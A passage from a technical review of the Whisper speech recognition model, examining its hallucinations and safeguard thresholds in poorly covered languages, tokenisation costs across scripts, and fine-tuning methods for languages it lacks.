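The rates do not follow the training hours. Hindi has by far the fewest hours in the table but a lower rate than Chinese, which has the most after English. French had the lowest rate, at 18%, followed by Dutch at 36%. The six languages in non-Latin scripts all had rates of at least 86%, so script may matter more than hours, but 15 languages are too few to be sure. None of the 15 is a token-only language, and none of the clips contained speech. The test therefore shows how the token affects what the model writes for noise. It does not measure how often the model invents text when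 someone speaks a language it was barely trained on.

There are only scattered observations for real speech. The Swiss German study found invented sentences in four of 16 transcribed conversations. In one, a woman talks about her mother's death, and the transcript includes "my wife, whom I loved so much", which nobody said. Swiss German has no token of its own, but the study found no pattern in the hallucinations and described them as a general problem with Whisper. The rate of one in four conversations also can't be compared with the 1% in AphasiaBank, because Whisper has many more chances to invent something in a whole conversation than in a short clip.

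Gaido and colleagues found that one-word transcripts were relatively rare in the languages Whisper handles best, such as English and German. This suggests that the problem is more common in languages it handles less well, but their paper gives no rates. They also trained a new model for Maltese on large-v3's transcripts. Its WER on FLEURS fell from 38.9% to 24.5% when they removed loops, one-word transcripts and recordings in other languages from the training data. They applied these filters together, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from removing hallucinations.

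The clearest case of extra text in a poorly covered language is the medium model's output in Rahman's test of Pashto, but most of the extra words came from repetition loops. None of these studies compares how often Whisper invents fluent sentences in well covered and poorly covered languages. That comparison would require people who know each language to listen to the recordings.

### The built-in safeguards

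The safeguards against bad windows, which Radford and colleagues tested only on long English recordings, work as follows:

1. The software decodes the window at temperature 0. In the original procedure, it uses beam search with five candidate texts.
2. It calculates the average log probability of the tokens. A value below −1 means that the model was unsure of its text.
3. It compresses the text, as a zip program would, and divides the original size by the compressed size. A ratio above 2.4 suggests a loop.
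4. If the text fails either check, the software tries again at a higher temperature, up to 1. If every attempt fails, it keeps the last one.
5. It discards the window as silent if the probability of the "no speech" token is above 0.6 and the average log probability is below −1.

The compression check works well against loops. "No" repeated 100 times takes about 300 bytes, which might shrink to 15, a ratio of 20. But a short stock phrase such as "thank you" has no repetition to compress, so it always passes.

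The silence check has a similar gap because it discards a sentence only when both conditions are met. Suppose the model assigns 95% to the "no speech" token, then writes "thanks for watching" with a probability of 80% per token. The average log probability is −0.22, well above −1, so the software keeps the sentence. Stock phrases are likely to pass this way because they were probably common in the training data. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026) used the default values of these two thresholds to classify audio without speech. It still counted hallucinations in 86.8% of the test clips for large-v3 and 72.6% for the small model.

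The "no speech" probability is more useful by itself. Borodin and colleagues found a cutoff for the small model that reduced the share of clips with invented words from 96.2% to 4.3% while rejecting at most 10% of clips with speech. They chose the cutoff using the same clips they tested it on, so it would probably do somewhat worse on new recordings.

Beam search can increase hallucinations. When Barański and colleagues added sounds to English speech, 19.5% of the transcripts contained a loop or a known hallucination when Whisper kept one candidate text, and 28.2% did when it kept five. Their figures imply that loops stayed at about 15% of transcripts while known hallucinations rose from about 5% to 15%. In a separate test with new sounds, using a speech detector called Silero to remove the parts without speech before transcription cut the word error rate from 104.8% to 8.0%.

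Many users do not have these safeguards. Zolkepli notes that vLLM, a program for running models on servers, offers neither the three thresholds nor the option to stop using earlier text as context.

### Do the thresholds suit other scripts?

The compression check may be too strict for scripts that use several bytes per letter. Each Hindi letter takes three bytes, and the first two are nearly always one of two combinations, so ordinary Hindi text compresses easily. Suppose 100 English letters shrink from 100 bytes to 80, a ratio of 1.25, while 100 Hindi letters shrink from 300 bytes to 120, a ratio of 2.5. The Hindi text would exceed the limit even though nothing in it is repeated, and the software would replace a good transcript with one generated more randomly.

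The probability check may be too lenient for the same scripts. If a letter is a single token and the model gives it a probability of 10%, its log probability is −2.3, far below the threshold of −1. In a rarer script, the tokeniser may split a letter into three tokens, one for each byte. The first two are easy to predict and have log probabilities near 0, so the average is about −0.77 and the text passes, even though the letter's overall probability is still about 10%.

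The silence check could also delete real speech in unlisted languages. The software reads the "no speech" probability at the point where the model would choose a language token, so "no speech" and the language tokens share the same 100%. If no language fits the audio well, "no speech" may get a larger share. The model is also likely to have low confidence in its text, which is the other condition for deletion.

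These three effects follow from how the checks work, but none of the studies above measured them. Borodin and colleagues showed that reducing invented text can make Whisper skip hard-to-recognise speech more often than clear speech. They retrained the small model's end-of-transcript token so that it would stop sooner when there was no speech. On new recordings, the share of non-speech clips with invented words fell from 91.7% to 3.3%. But the model also wrote nothing for 8.0% of clean speech clips, 38.7% of accented speech clips and 42.7% of speech clips with heavy noise.

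## Why does the model fail in these ways?

Most explanations of Whisper's failures are inferences from its design and training data. Researchers have tested only a few of them by changing part of the model and measuring the effect on its output.

### Familiar text fills the gaps

Whisper's decoder is a language model that also takes account of sound. Bayes' theorem separates these two influences on the next token $y_i$, given the earlier tokens $y_{<i}$ and the audio $x$:

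$$P(y_i \mid y_{<i}, x)=\underbrace{P(y_i \mid y_{<i})}_{\text{text alone}}\times\underbrace{\frac{P(x \mid y_{<i},\,y_i)}{P(x \mid y_{<i})}}_{\text{fit of the audio}}$$

Suppose the decoder has written "thanks for", and the text alone gives "watching" a probability of 80%, "listening" 15% and "waiting" 5%. If the speaker clearly says "waiting", the audio might fit that word 200 times better than the other two, which raises its probability to 91%. If the clip contains only traffic noise, the audio fits all three words equally well and "watching" stays at 80%. Speech in an unfamiliar language could have the same effect as noise if the model cannot link the sounds to words. The formula describes only Whisper's behaviour, because Whisper does not calculate the two factors separately.

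The best evidence for this account comes from an early version of Whisper. Radford and colleagues noticed that it added speakers' names to its transcripts, and that these names were plausible but almost always wrong. Many training transcripts named the speaker, although 30 seconds of audio rarely reveal who is talking. The names stopped appearing after the team briefly trained the model further on transcripts without them, so the error came from the training text.

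Whisper's output for audio without speech also fits this explanation. In the large test by Barański and colleagues, the model invented 41,231 different texts. Only 1,270 of them occurred more than once, but these made up 67% of all hallucinations. When the team shortened or lengthened clips, the additional hallucinations were mostly among the 30 most common phrases, regardless of what Whisper had produced for the same sound at its original length. The stock phrases that Zolkepli collected match only about a fifth of outputs for speech, a much smaller share than for clips without speech from the same source.

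*Calm-Whisper* (Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues, 2025) tested large-v3 on 8,732 short clips of city sounds. The model output text for 99.97% of them, and for 55% it output "so". A Conformer-CTC model from NVIDIA, which does not use its own earlier output to predict the next token, output text for only 13.5%. The two models were also trained on different data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the decoder.

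The same account probably explains repetition loops. Once a phrase has occurred several times, the text alone makes another repetition likely, and each repetition makes the next more likely. These tests used noise, music or English, so the whole account remains an inference for poorly covered languages.

### An instruction missing from the training data

OpenAI's sorting rule paired the token-only languages only with English text, so the sequence "Pashto, transcribe" never occurred in the published training data. Radford and colleagues trained Whisper to predict the instruction tokens as well as the transcript, and the correct token after "Pashto" was always "translate", so the probability of "transcribe" at that point should be close to zero. When a user asks for a transcript, the software inserts the "transcribe" token anyway. The decoder then has to perform a task it learned in other languages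 on a language for which it was trained to write only English.

This is an inference from OpenAI's chart of training hours. Anyone could check it on the open models by reading the probability of "transcribe" after each language token, but none of the studies discussed here reports this check. *Fine-tuning Whisper for Pashto ASR* (Rahman, 2026) describes Pashto as absent from the original training data, but the chart shows 63 hours of Pashto speech with English text, so only the transcription data is missing.

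The lack of correctly spelled text may matter more than the unfamiliar combination of tokens, which cannot explain the failures by itself. If large-v3 simply followed its training, it would write English after the Pashto token, but it mostly writes Pashto words in letters that Arabic, Persian and Urdu share. Large-v2 transcribes Māori with a word error rate (WER) of 38.5% despite having no training examples of Māori transcription. Bengali and Telugu did have transcription examples, though only a few hours of them, and their WERs are still around 100%.

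The inference may not hold for large-v3, because large-v2 produced most of large-v3's training transcripts. If OpenAI included Pashto recordings, large-v3's training data did contain "Pashto, transcribe", followed by large-v2's faulty spelling.

### Tokens per letter

In Ethiopic, Khmer and Lao script, the decoder may need three tokens, one per byte, to write a single letter. Singh and colleagues ran Whisper's tokeniser on text in 102 languages, and their counts for some scripts are close to this worst case:

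| Language | Characters per token | Tokens per 100 characters |
|---|---|---|
| English | 4.83 | 21 |
| Greek | 1.98 | 51 |
| Hindi | 1.02 | 98 |
| Khmer | 0.48 | 208 |
| Amharic | 0.43 | 233 |
| Lao | 0.37 | 270 |

The counts appear to include spaces, so the averages slightly understate the number of tokens per letter. Amharic text uses only 1.4% of Whisper's vocabulary, compared with 15.5% for English.

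Whisper's tokeniser also breaks up words in scripts that write vowels as combining marks. It is based on GPT-2's tokeniser, which treats a word as an unbroken run of letters, and Unicode does not class vowel signs as letters. The tokeniser therefore splits words at each sign and never merges across the split. *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters* (2026) compares two Nepali tokenisers that differ only in this rule. The one that splits at vowel signs needs 4.78 tokens per word and the other needs 1.58, a difference that more training text cannot remove.

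Long token sequences may not fit in the decoder, which holds 448 tokens. By default, OpenAI's software uses at most 224 of them for new text and reserves the rest mainly for the previous window's transcript. We can estimate how many tokens 30 seconds of speech requires by combining the token counts with speaking rates. *Overcoming Decoder Inconsistencies in Whisper for Dravidian and Low-Resource Languages* (Kumar, Tripathi and Wasnik, 2026) gives the total words and hours for eight languages in Kathbath, a collection of read speech from India.

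| Language | Words in 30 seconds | Tokens per word | Tokens in 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 67 | 4.9 | 326 |
| Tamil | 50 | 7.5 | 370 |
| Marathi | 54 | 7.3 | 393 |
| Kannada | 43 | 13.1 | 558 |
| Malayalam | 30 | 19.5 | 594 |
| Telugu | 45 | 13.7 | 616 |
| Bengali | 51 | 12.4 | 632 |
| Gujarati | 59 | 14.1 | 829 |

None of the eight fits into 224 tokens, and five exceed 448. A Gujarati speaker would use up the default allowance in about eight seconds, while English at 150 words per minute needs only about 90 tokens for 30 seconds. In Amharic, 448 tokens hold about 38 words, so anyone who speaks faster than 76 words per minute would exceed the limit. Khmer and Lao probably exceed it too, because 448 tokens hold about 215 Khmer or 166 Lao characters, and the Kathbath speakers read at least 300 characters in 30 seconds.

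These are rough estimates, because the token counts and speaking rates come from different texts. An overflow explains only missing text, and missing words cannot push the WER above 100%, so large-v2's 102.7% in Gujarati must have another cause as well.

### Does tokenisation reduce accuracy?

Longer sequences take more time. Singh and colleagues found that large-v3 generated about 73 tokens per second whether it used its own tokeniser or one made for a single language. The median time per clip with its own tokeniser was 0.7 seconds for languages in Latin script and 1.6 seconds for those in South and Southeast Asian scripts.

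The effect on accuracy is less clear. Each extra token is another chance to make a mistake. If each token independently had a 99% chance of being correct, an English word would be correct 98.8% of the time and an Amharic word 88.9%. In practice, some bytes in a letter are easy to predict, so the gap should be smaller.

Among languages related to Hindi, those with more characters per token tend to have lower error rates. Marathi and Nepali have about 0.9 characters per token and much lower WERs than Gujarati, Punjabi and Bengali, which have between 0.41 and 0.54. Other comparisons do not fit this pattern. Telugu (0.56) and Kannada (0.61) have almost the same number of characters per token, but large-v2 makes far more errors in Telugu. Hebrew has nearly as many characters per token as Greek but twice the error rate. Shona, which uses Latin script, has 2.71 characters per token but a WER above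 100%.

An experiment by Singh and colleagues seems to show a large effect. They fine-tuned large-v3 on each language with its original tokeniser, then repeated the process with a tokeniser made for that language and additional training on text. A third version had the additional text but kept the original tokeniser. These are the resulting character error rates (CER):

| Language | Original tokeniser | Original tokeniser, extra text | New tokeniser, extra text |
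|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 49.4% | 51.0% | 9.1% |
| Telugu | 62.0% | 60.6% | 13.0% |
| Khmer | 82.9% | 81.7% | 26.0% |

The extra text made almost no difference without the new tokeniser. But the decoding settings probably exaggerate the tokeniser's effect. They prevented the model from repeating any sequence of three tokens in an output, so a letter that takes three tokens could appear only once. In Gujarati, the fine-tuned model with the original tokeniser had a CER of 77.4%, compared with 20.2% for large-v3 before fine-tuning. This also suggests that something besides the tokeniser went wrong.

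Results with other settings suggest that tokenisation has a smaller effect on accuracy. Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned Whisper medium without changing its tokeniser and reached a WER of 12.6% in Bengali and 23.9% in Tamil, even though Bengali needs more tokens per word. *BBPE16* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) encoded text in two-byte units, which reduced the number of tokens in Chinese by up to 10.4%, while accuracy stayed the same or improved in its tests. Inefficient tokenisation therefore measurably slows transcription and probably causes errors, but its effect on errors has not been well isolated.

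### Uncertainty in the decoder

In *Beyond WER*, Liang, Ballier and colleagues (2025) had large-v2 transcribe about ten minutes of Common Voice recordings in each of 20 languages, from German (13,344 hours of transcribed training audio) to Basque (21 hours). They gave the model the correct language token for each clip, then went back through its output and recorded the 50 most likely tokens at each step.

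They then looked up the correct token's rank in each list, counting a missing token as rank 51. In their example, the model transcribed the Turkish word "Silahlar" ("weapons") as "Selamun Aleykum" ("peace be upon you"). Six of the seven correct tokens, including the start and end markers, had ranks between 1 and 7, and the seventh was missing, so the average rank was 10.1. Without the missing token, it would have been 3.3. The average does not show how often the correct token came first.

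The correct tokens ranked higher in languages with more training hours, and the model gave its chosen tokens higher probabilities. Its uncertainty, measured as entropy, was lower:

$$H=-\sum_{k=1}^{50}p_k\log_2 p_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability of the $k$-th candidate, rescaled so that the 50 probabilities add up to 100%. Entropy is 0 bits when one candidate is certain and 1 bit when two candidates split the probability equally. All three trends were statistically significant (p < 0.001). Estonian and Azerbaijani were partial exceptions, with good average ranks but relatively high WERs. Liang and colleagues suggest that a single wrong token can cause further errors even when the model usually ranks the correct token highly.

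They also found that Welsh, Lithuanian, Latvian and Basque had similar patterns of candidate tokens, although only Lithuanian and Latvian are closely related. They interpreted this as a generic way of decoding languages with little data. In a larger follow-up, *Toward Equitable Speech Recognition*, Liang (2026) counted the different candidate tokens for 49 languages in several scripts and found little connection between that count and training hours, which gives the idea less support.

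Both studies left out the languages in which Whisper does worst. The 2025 study covered only languages written in Latin script and excluded those with a WER above 60%, and the follow-up excluded those with a CER above 30%. Applying the trends they measured to languages such as Amharic or Pashto is therefore an inference. Low decoder confidence also does not show where the problem starts, because the encoder may have passed on unclear information.

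### Long words in Dravidian languages

Tamil, Telugu, Kannada and Malayalam belong to the Dravidian family, whose languages often build long words from many parts. In Kathbath, the average Malayalam word has 9.1 characters and occurs 3.3 times, while the average Hindi word has 4.0 characters and occurs 18.9 times. A model therefore gets fewer examples of each Malayalam word. After Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned Whisper medium, its WER was 36.0% in Malayalam and 10.7% in Hindi.

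Most of the errors were in words from the training data. In Malayalam, such words accounted for 24.1 of the 36.0 percentage points of error, mainly through substitutions. The researchers concluded that the decoder often identifies the right word but spells it inconsistently, because it poorly balances self-attention, which draws on the text so far, with cross-attention, which draws on the encoder's output. But a misrecognized sound can also produce a small error in a familiar word, so the errors alone do not prove this explanation.

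They tested it by adding small networks that adjust the weight of each source at every step. They also fed the decoder's provisional predictions back into its last layer. Together, these changes reduced the average WER across eight Indian languages from 19.8% to 18.5%. In Malayalam it fell from 36.0% to 33.4%, a relative reduction of 7%, compared with 11% in Bengali, which is not Dravidian. The decoder's design therefore affects accuracy, but the changes left most of the errors in place and did not help Dravidian languages more than others.

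Splitting words into their meaningful parts had a larger effect and lowered the Malayalam WER to 27.9%. Some of that gain may come from how errors are counted. If one part of a three-part word is wrong, the whole word counts as an error before the split, but only one unit in three does afterwards.

### Is the encoder or the decoder at fault?

In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin and colleagues looked for signs of hallucination in the encoder, before the decoder writes anything. They took clips without speech and labeled each one a hallucination if Whisper's silence check would not discard it. They then used a simple classifier to tell the two groups apart from the encoder's output. Given one clip from each group, the classifier ranked the pair correctly about 80% of the time for large-v3, compared with 50% by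 chance. Later encoder layers gave better results than earlier ones.

The classifier used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites the encoder's 1,280 values at each position as 10,240 features, of which only 50 are active at a time. The team then steered the model by shifting the ten features most closely linked to hallucination. Steering in two layers cut large-v3's hallucination rate on the full test set from 86.88% to 27.33%.

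Wang and colleagues achieved a similar reduction in the decoder. Each of its 32 layers has 20 self-attention heads, which process the text so far in parallel. The researchers switched off three of the 20 in every layer, and in a separate experiment they retrained only those three on noise paired with empty transcripts. Both teams used the same collection of city sounds:

| Change to large-v3 | Part of the model | Hallucination rate | WER on clean English audiobooks |
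|---|---|---|---|
| Steering in two layers | Encoder | 96.0% → 19.9% | 2.1% → 3.7% |
| Three heads per layer switched off | Decoder | 99.97% → 24.1% | 2.1% → 3.6% |
| Three heads per layer retrained | Decoder | 99.97% → 15.5% | 2.1% → 2.2% |

The rates are not directly comparable, because Wang and colleagues counted every clip with any output. Neither result shows where hallucinations originate. The decoder depends on the encoder's output, so changing either part can interrupt the same process. Aparin and colleagues can reasonably conclude that the encoder is involved, but they cannot rule out the decoder.

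The steering also made Chinese transcription much worse, although it works on English audio. The setting that reduced hallucinations to 27.33% raised the CER on FLEURS from 9.3% to 59.9%. Passing the signal through the autoencoder without any steering raised it to 19.1%, averaged over the layers. The researchers suspect that the autoencoder was trained without Chinese speech.

The translation results are better evidence of why Whisper fails on speech in poorly covered languages. Whisper can translate Malayalam and Kabuverdianu, so the encoder must pass on enough information to recognise many words. This suggests that the decoder is the weak part in transcription. In Irish, where translation also fails, the encoder may not distinguish the sounds well enough, or the decoder may never have learned to connect them with words in any language. Neither team tried its method on speech in a poorly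 covered language, so their results cannot show which part is at fault.

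## Can Whisper be taught a language it lacks?

Fine-tuning can teach Whisper to transcribe a language it lacks, often with only about ten hours of transcribed speech. With that much data, the word error rate (WER) after fine-tuning ranges from about 11% in Asturian to more than 60% in Oromo. The gains are often smaller on recordings unlike those used for fine-tuning, and the model can get much worse at languages it previously handled well.

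### Whisper and a model trained without transcripts

In *Comparison of Multilingual Self-Supervised and Weakly-Supervised Speech Pre-Training* (2023), Rouditchenko, Khurana and colleagues fine-tuned Whisper and Meta's XLS-R on 13 languages that neither model had trained on. XLS-R learned from 436,000 hours of untranscribed speech in 128 languages by predicting hidden stretches of audio from the rest, a method called self-supervised learning. It cannot write text until someone fine-tunes it.

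The team trained a separate copy of each model for each language on FLEURS (about 12 hours per language). They did the same for 18 languages that were already in both models' training data. These are the average WERs after fine-tuning:

| Model | 13 new languages | 18 familiar languages |
|---|---|---|
| XLS-R, 317 million parameters | 36.5% | 22.5% |
| XLS-R, 965 million parameters | 34.1% | 18.9% |
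| Whisper small | 46.4% | 22.7% |
| Whisper medium | 39.5% | 15.8% |
| Whisper large-v2 | 40.8% | 16.3% |

XLS-R made fewer errors in the new languages, while the two larger Whisper models did better in the familiar ones. Large-v2 did slightly worse than medium, but the team had to train it with smaller batches and a lower learning rate, so this doesn't show that larger models adapt less well.

Rouditchenko and colleagues attribute XLS-R's lead to its training on more speech in related languages. By their count, XLS-R trained on about 1,500 hours from the Atlantic-Congo family, which includes Xhosa, Igbo and Wolof, and Whisper trained on 5.4 hours. In Xhosa, the smaller XLS-R had a WER of 33.0% and Whisper medium had 40.4%. In Asturian and Kabuverdianu, which are close to Spanish and Portuguese, Whisper medium's WER was about 2.5 points lower than XLS-R's.

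But the 5.4 hours are only Whisper's transcription data for Swahili. OpenAI's chart also lists about 1,000 hours of translation data for Swahili, Yoruba, Shona and Lingala, which belong to the same family. If those labels are correct, the two models were trained on similar amounts of related speech, and the hours alone may not explain the gap. The gap may also arise because XLS-R gets a new output layer with only the target language's characters, while Whisper has to adapt a decoder that has already learned to spell other languages.

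The comparison suggests that supervised training prepares a model best for languages with many transcripts. In the familiar languages, the team's trend line predicts that XLS-R overtakes Whisper medium only if XLS-R trained on at least nine times as many hours of the language. But recordings without transcripts are much easier to collect, so a self-supervised model can cover more languages.

Fine-tuning also helps with languages that Whisper lists but was barely trained to transcribe. Whisper's training data included 1.1 hours of transcribed Maltese, and fine-tuning cut the medium model's WER in that language from 118.4% to 19.6%.

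### Choosing a language token

During fine-tuning, the training program gives Whisper a recording and the opening tokens, compares its predictions with the correct transcript, and adjusts the weights to make that transcript more likely. The tokeniser can already encode text in any script, so an unlisted language lacks only its own language token.

The simplest solution is to reuse the token of a listed language, and the choice of token matters little after fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, large-v3's WER in Irish varied by 20 points depending on the token. After Qian and colleagues fine-tuned it on 12 hours of Irish, the WER was between 43.7% and 44.7% with the English, Welsh, Occitan or Spanish token, and 44.5% with a new Irish one. Rouditchenko and colleagues also found little difference between tokens and used the English one for all 13 new languages.

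Leaving the token out is riskier. *WaxalNet* reports that Whisper small, fine-tuned on Luganda without one, wrote long passages of English for 124 of 638 test clips. Shorter training raised the number to 192. The paper suggests that the model identified the speech as English.

A new token needs an embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model (1,280 of them in the large versions). One option is to build it from the embeddings of similar languages. The software runs Whisper's language detection on recordings of the new language and averages the existing embeddings $e_l$, weighted by the probability $p_l$ of each language:

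$$e_{\text{new}}=\sum_{l} p_l\,e_l$$

If the model identifies Kyrgyz speech as Kazakh with 70% probability and as Turkish with 30%, the Kyrgyz embedding starts as 70% Kazakh and 30% Turkish. This is a sensible starting point, but the results for Irish suggest that it makes little difference if training changes all the weights. It should matter more when most of the weights stay fixed.

Two other methods also use similar languages. *LoRA-Whisper* (2024) uses Whisper's language detection to find the language closest to the new one, then uses what the model learned from that language to help train the new one. *Language-Aware Prompt Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Seamless Language Expansion in Multilingual ASR* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains small sets of numbers that the model receives as extra input, some shared between languages and some specific to one. On three FLEURS languages,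 this did 16% better than training extra input for the decoder alone.

### Training all the weights or only a few

Full fine-tuning changes all of Whisper's weights, which takes a lot of memory and produces a new copy of the model for each language. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves each weight matrix unchanged and trains two much smaller matrices, whose product it adds to the original. For a matrix of 1,280 by 1,280 values, LoRA with a rank of 8 trains 20,480 values instead of about 1.6 million.

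Qian and colleagues compared several methods on large-v3. In the smallest, they trained only the embedding of a new token. In another, they trained 20 vectors placed before the decoder's input. The table shows the WER on FLEURS, with the hours of training data in brackets:

| What they trained | Share of parameters | Irish (12.1) | Asturian (7.5) | Sorani Kurdish (10.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 110.4% | 47.5% | 110.8% |
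| New language token | 0.00008% | 81.4% | 29.8% | 95.2% |
| 20 input vectors | 0.001% | 74.9% | 19.4% | 61.4% |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 0.13% | 54.8% | 14.0% | 41.3% |
| All weights | 100% | 43.7% | 11.4% | 32.9% |

The token alone removes more than a third of the errors in Asturian, probably because the model can already write something close to Asturian. Sorani Kurdish needs much larger changes.

LoRA can nearly match full fine-tuning if it has enough parameters. Mishra and colleagues adapted Whisper medium to Asturian, Sorani Kurdish and Kyrgyz on FLEURS. Full fine-tuning on 9.3 hours of speech cut Kyrgyz WER from 90.5% to 18.4%. LoRA with 9.8% of the model's parameters came within 2.3 points of full fine-tuning in all three languages, while LoRA with 0.6% was 3.6 to 8.8 points worse.

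The team also developed a method that first analyses 256 training examples to select which parts of the model to change. With the same 0.6% of the parameters, it reached 21.9% in Kyrgyz, compared with 25.6% for LoRA. In Mandarin, which Whisper already handled well, full fine-tuning raised the character error rate (CER) from 8.9% to 10.0%.

### Strategies for Pashto

Rahman found a much larger gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning in Pashto. The study trained Whisper base on about 58 hours from version 20 of Common Voice and tested it on 2,800 other clips:

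| Method | WER |
|---|---|
| All weights | 21.2% |
| First two of six encoder layers kept fixed | 36.0% |
| LoRA, 3.2% of parameters | 54.6% |
| Urdu model, then all weights on Pashto | 65.8% |

Rahman did not run the original model on these clips, but its WER was far above 100% on a later version of Common Voice.

The ranking depends partly on the settings. Rahman applied LoRA to only two of the attention matrices in each layer, whereas Mishra and colleagues applied it to four. Rahman notes that other settings might narrow the gap. The Urdu model's poor result doesn't show that training on Urdu first is a bad idea, because the model was trained on Pashto at a twentieth of the learning rate used for full fine-tuning, and nobody had published its accuracy in Urdu.

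The 21.2% may also be too low. The WER Rahman reports for each method equals the best value in its training log, so Rahman seems to have used the test clips to help choose which version of the model to score. Rahman also trained on Common Voice's validated clips, which normally include the official test clips, though Rahman says the test clips were held out.

A second series used about 113 hours from version 24 of Common Voice and a larger test set of 13,791 clips:

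| Model | WER before | WER after |
|---|---|---|
| base | 171.4% | 27.1% |
| small | 120.4% | 24.9% |
| large-v3-turbo | 110.2% | 23.4% |

Turbo has 11 times as many parameters as base, but its WER was less than four points lower. Rahman trained only the base model on recordings that had been randomly sped up, slowed down or mixed with noise. Without these changes, but with otherwise identical settings, the base model's WER was 34.4%, so the small model and turbo might also have improved with them.

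The amount of audio alone does not predict how well fine-tuning works across languages. When Rouditchenko and colleagues fine-tuned Whisper medium on Common Voice, the WER was 24.7% in Luganda, which had 409 validated hours, and 10.6% in Dhivehi, which had 38. Toki Pona, an invented language with a tiny vocabulary, had only eight hours and a WER of 4.1%.

### Spontaneous speech in 19 African languages

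Most of these results come from people reading sentences aloud. *WaxalNet* uses WAXAL, a collection in which speakers of 19 African languages describe pictures in their own words. Each language has between about 25 and 190 hours of training data. Whisper lists only four of the 19:

| Language | large-v3 as released | Whisper small, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 117.3% | 29.6% |
| Lingala | 78.4% | 35.4% |
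| Malagasy | 100.8% | 18.8% |
| Shona | 110.8% | 26.4% |

The fine-tuned Whisper small has less than a sixth of large-v3's parameters but makes far fewer errors. Its average WER across all 19 languages was 38.3%, compared with 44.8% for the tiny model. The hardest language was Ikposo, which is spoken in Togo and Ghana. Whisper small still had a WER of 72.9% on it after training on 82 hours of audio.

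A fine-tuned version of Meta's MMS, a largely self-supervised model, averaged 36.2%. It did significantly better than Whisper small in five of the six Bantu languages, which are a branch of the Atlantic-Congo family. Whisper small was ahead in four of the five Afro-Asiatic languages, including Oromo, where XLS-R had beaten it in the 2023 comparison. So one kind of model's advantage in a language family does not always carry over to another model or dataset.

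The team also tested whether Whisper's type of decoder explains its weakness in Bantu languages. Meta's Omnilingual model comes with two decoders for the same encoder. One writes text token by token, as Whisper does, and the other labels each short stretch of audio separately. After fine-tuning, the token-by-token decoder had a lower WER than the other in 18 of the 19 languages, including all six Bantu ones. Whisper's weakness therefore probably comes from its training data rather than its type of decoder. The comparison is imperfect because the token-by-token decoder adds 1.3 billion parameters.

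Fine-tuning did not remove repetition loops, which the team found in 1.2% of the tiny model's outputs and 0.6% of the small model's. In one clip in Soga, a language of Uganda, the model transcribed the beginning correctly and then wrote "emiti" more than 100 times. The Omnilingual model with the token-by-token decoder looped in only 0.01% of clips, so frequent looping is not inherent to this type of decoder.

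### Can other languages replace the missing data?

The *WaxalNet* team also trained Whisper small on 18 of the languages and tested it on the remaining one. They did this for three unlisted languages and compared the results with models trained on the language itself:

| Language | Trained on the 18 others | Trained on the language, same settings | Trained on the language, main settings |
|---|---|---|---|
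| Luganda | 84.1% | not reported | 24.9% |
| Ewe | 102.0% | 78.5% | 32.9% |
| Fula | 132.0% | 55.1% | 42.7% |

Training on other languages did not replace training on the language itself, even in Luganda, which has close relatives among the other 18. (The team left out one Luganda result because of the English passages.) The last two columns show the effect of the training settings. The main settings, which had a learning rate ten times as high and allowed longer training, more than halved the errors in Ewe with the same recordings.

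Related languages may still help when some data exists in the target language. Rafkin, DeGenaro and Yang (2026), in *Task Arithmetic with Support Languages for Low-Resource ASR*, tested this in 23 languages for a Mozilla challenge. They fine-tuned one copy of Whisper on the target language and another on one or more related languages. For Puno Quechua, they combined data from 13 other Quechuan languages.

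They then subtracted Whisper's original weights $\theta$ from the weights of the related-language model $\theta_S$. The difference represents what that model learned, and they added a fraction $\lambda$ of it to the weights of the target-language model $\theta_T$:

$$\theta_{\text{final}}=\theta_T+\lambda(\theta_S-\theta)$$

For the tiny model, this lowered the WER by an average of 3.5%, apparently in percentage points, and by at most 9.9%. The gains tended to be larger when the two languages shared more tokens. But the team chose $\lambda$ separately for each language using the same development clips they used to report the gains. If the related language doesn't help, $\lambda$ can be set to zero, which leaves the WER unchanged, so these figures probably slightly overstate how well the method would work on new recordings.

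For large-v3, the team combined LoRA matrices instead. The average gain was 5.4%, but in many languages the model still did worse than the tiny model. The team suggests that unsuitable settings or too little training data may be why. A fine-tuned MMS model supplied by the organisers beat most of the team's systems.

### Adding a text language model

Written text is usually easier to find than transcribed speech. *Whisper-LM* (de Zuazo, Navas and colleagues, 2025) used written text to help fine-tuned Whisper models choose between possible transcripts in Basque, Galician, Catalan and Spanish. All four are on Whisper's language list, but Whisper was trained on few hours of transcribed speech in Basque and Galician.

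The team first fine-tuned each version of Whisper on 25.9 hours of Basque and 23.1 hours of Galician from Common Voice. Fine-tuning removed 76% of the medium model's word errors on the Basque test clips and 68% on the Galician ones. On recordings from other collections, the reduction was 62% to 68% in Basque and 41% to 52% in Galician.

They then trained a simple language model on 27 million written sentences per language. It estimates how likely each word is after the previous four. During beam search, the software scores each candidate text $c$ for the audio $x$ with both models:

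$$Q(c\mid x)=\log P_{\text{Whisper}}(c\mid x)+\alpha\log P_{\text{text}}(c)+\beta\cdot\text{words}(c)$$

The weight $\alpha$ sets how much the language model counts, and $\beta$ keeps the software from favouring short texts. Suppose Whisper gives one candidate a probability of 50% and another 40%, but the language model gives the second ten times the probability of the first. With $\alpha$ at 0.3, the language model doubles the second candidate's score relative to the first ($10^{0.3}\approx2$), so the software chooses the second.

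The language model removed up to 51% of the remaining errors on Common Voice and up to 34% on other collections. Large language models produced smaller but more consistent gains. Their scores measured how confidently the model could predict the next token rather than how likely the existing words were, which may have limited the benefit. The method also requires plenty of text in the language, and many unlisted languages have little.

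### What the model forgets

Fine-tuning on one language can damage others, because they share the same weights. Qian and colleagues tested large-v3 on five languages before and after full fine-tuning on Irish:

| Language | Before | After fine-tuning on Irish | With protection for Welsh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irish | 110.4% | 43.7% | 47.0% |
| English | 4.1% | 6.1% | 4.5% |
| Spanish | 2.8% | 4.1% | 3.0% |
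| Welsh | 27.5% | 96.8% | 66.1% |
| Occitan | 64.2% | 79.8% | 71.3% |

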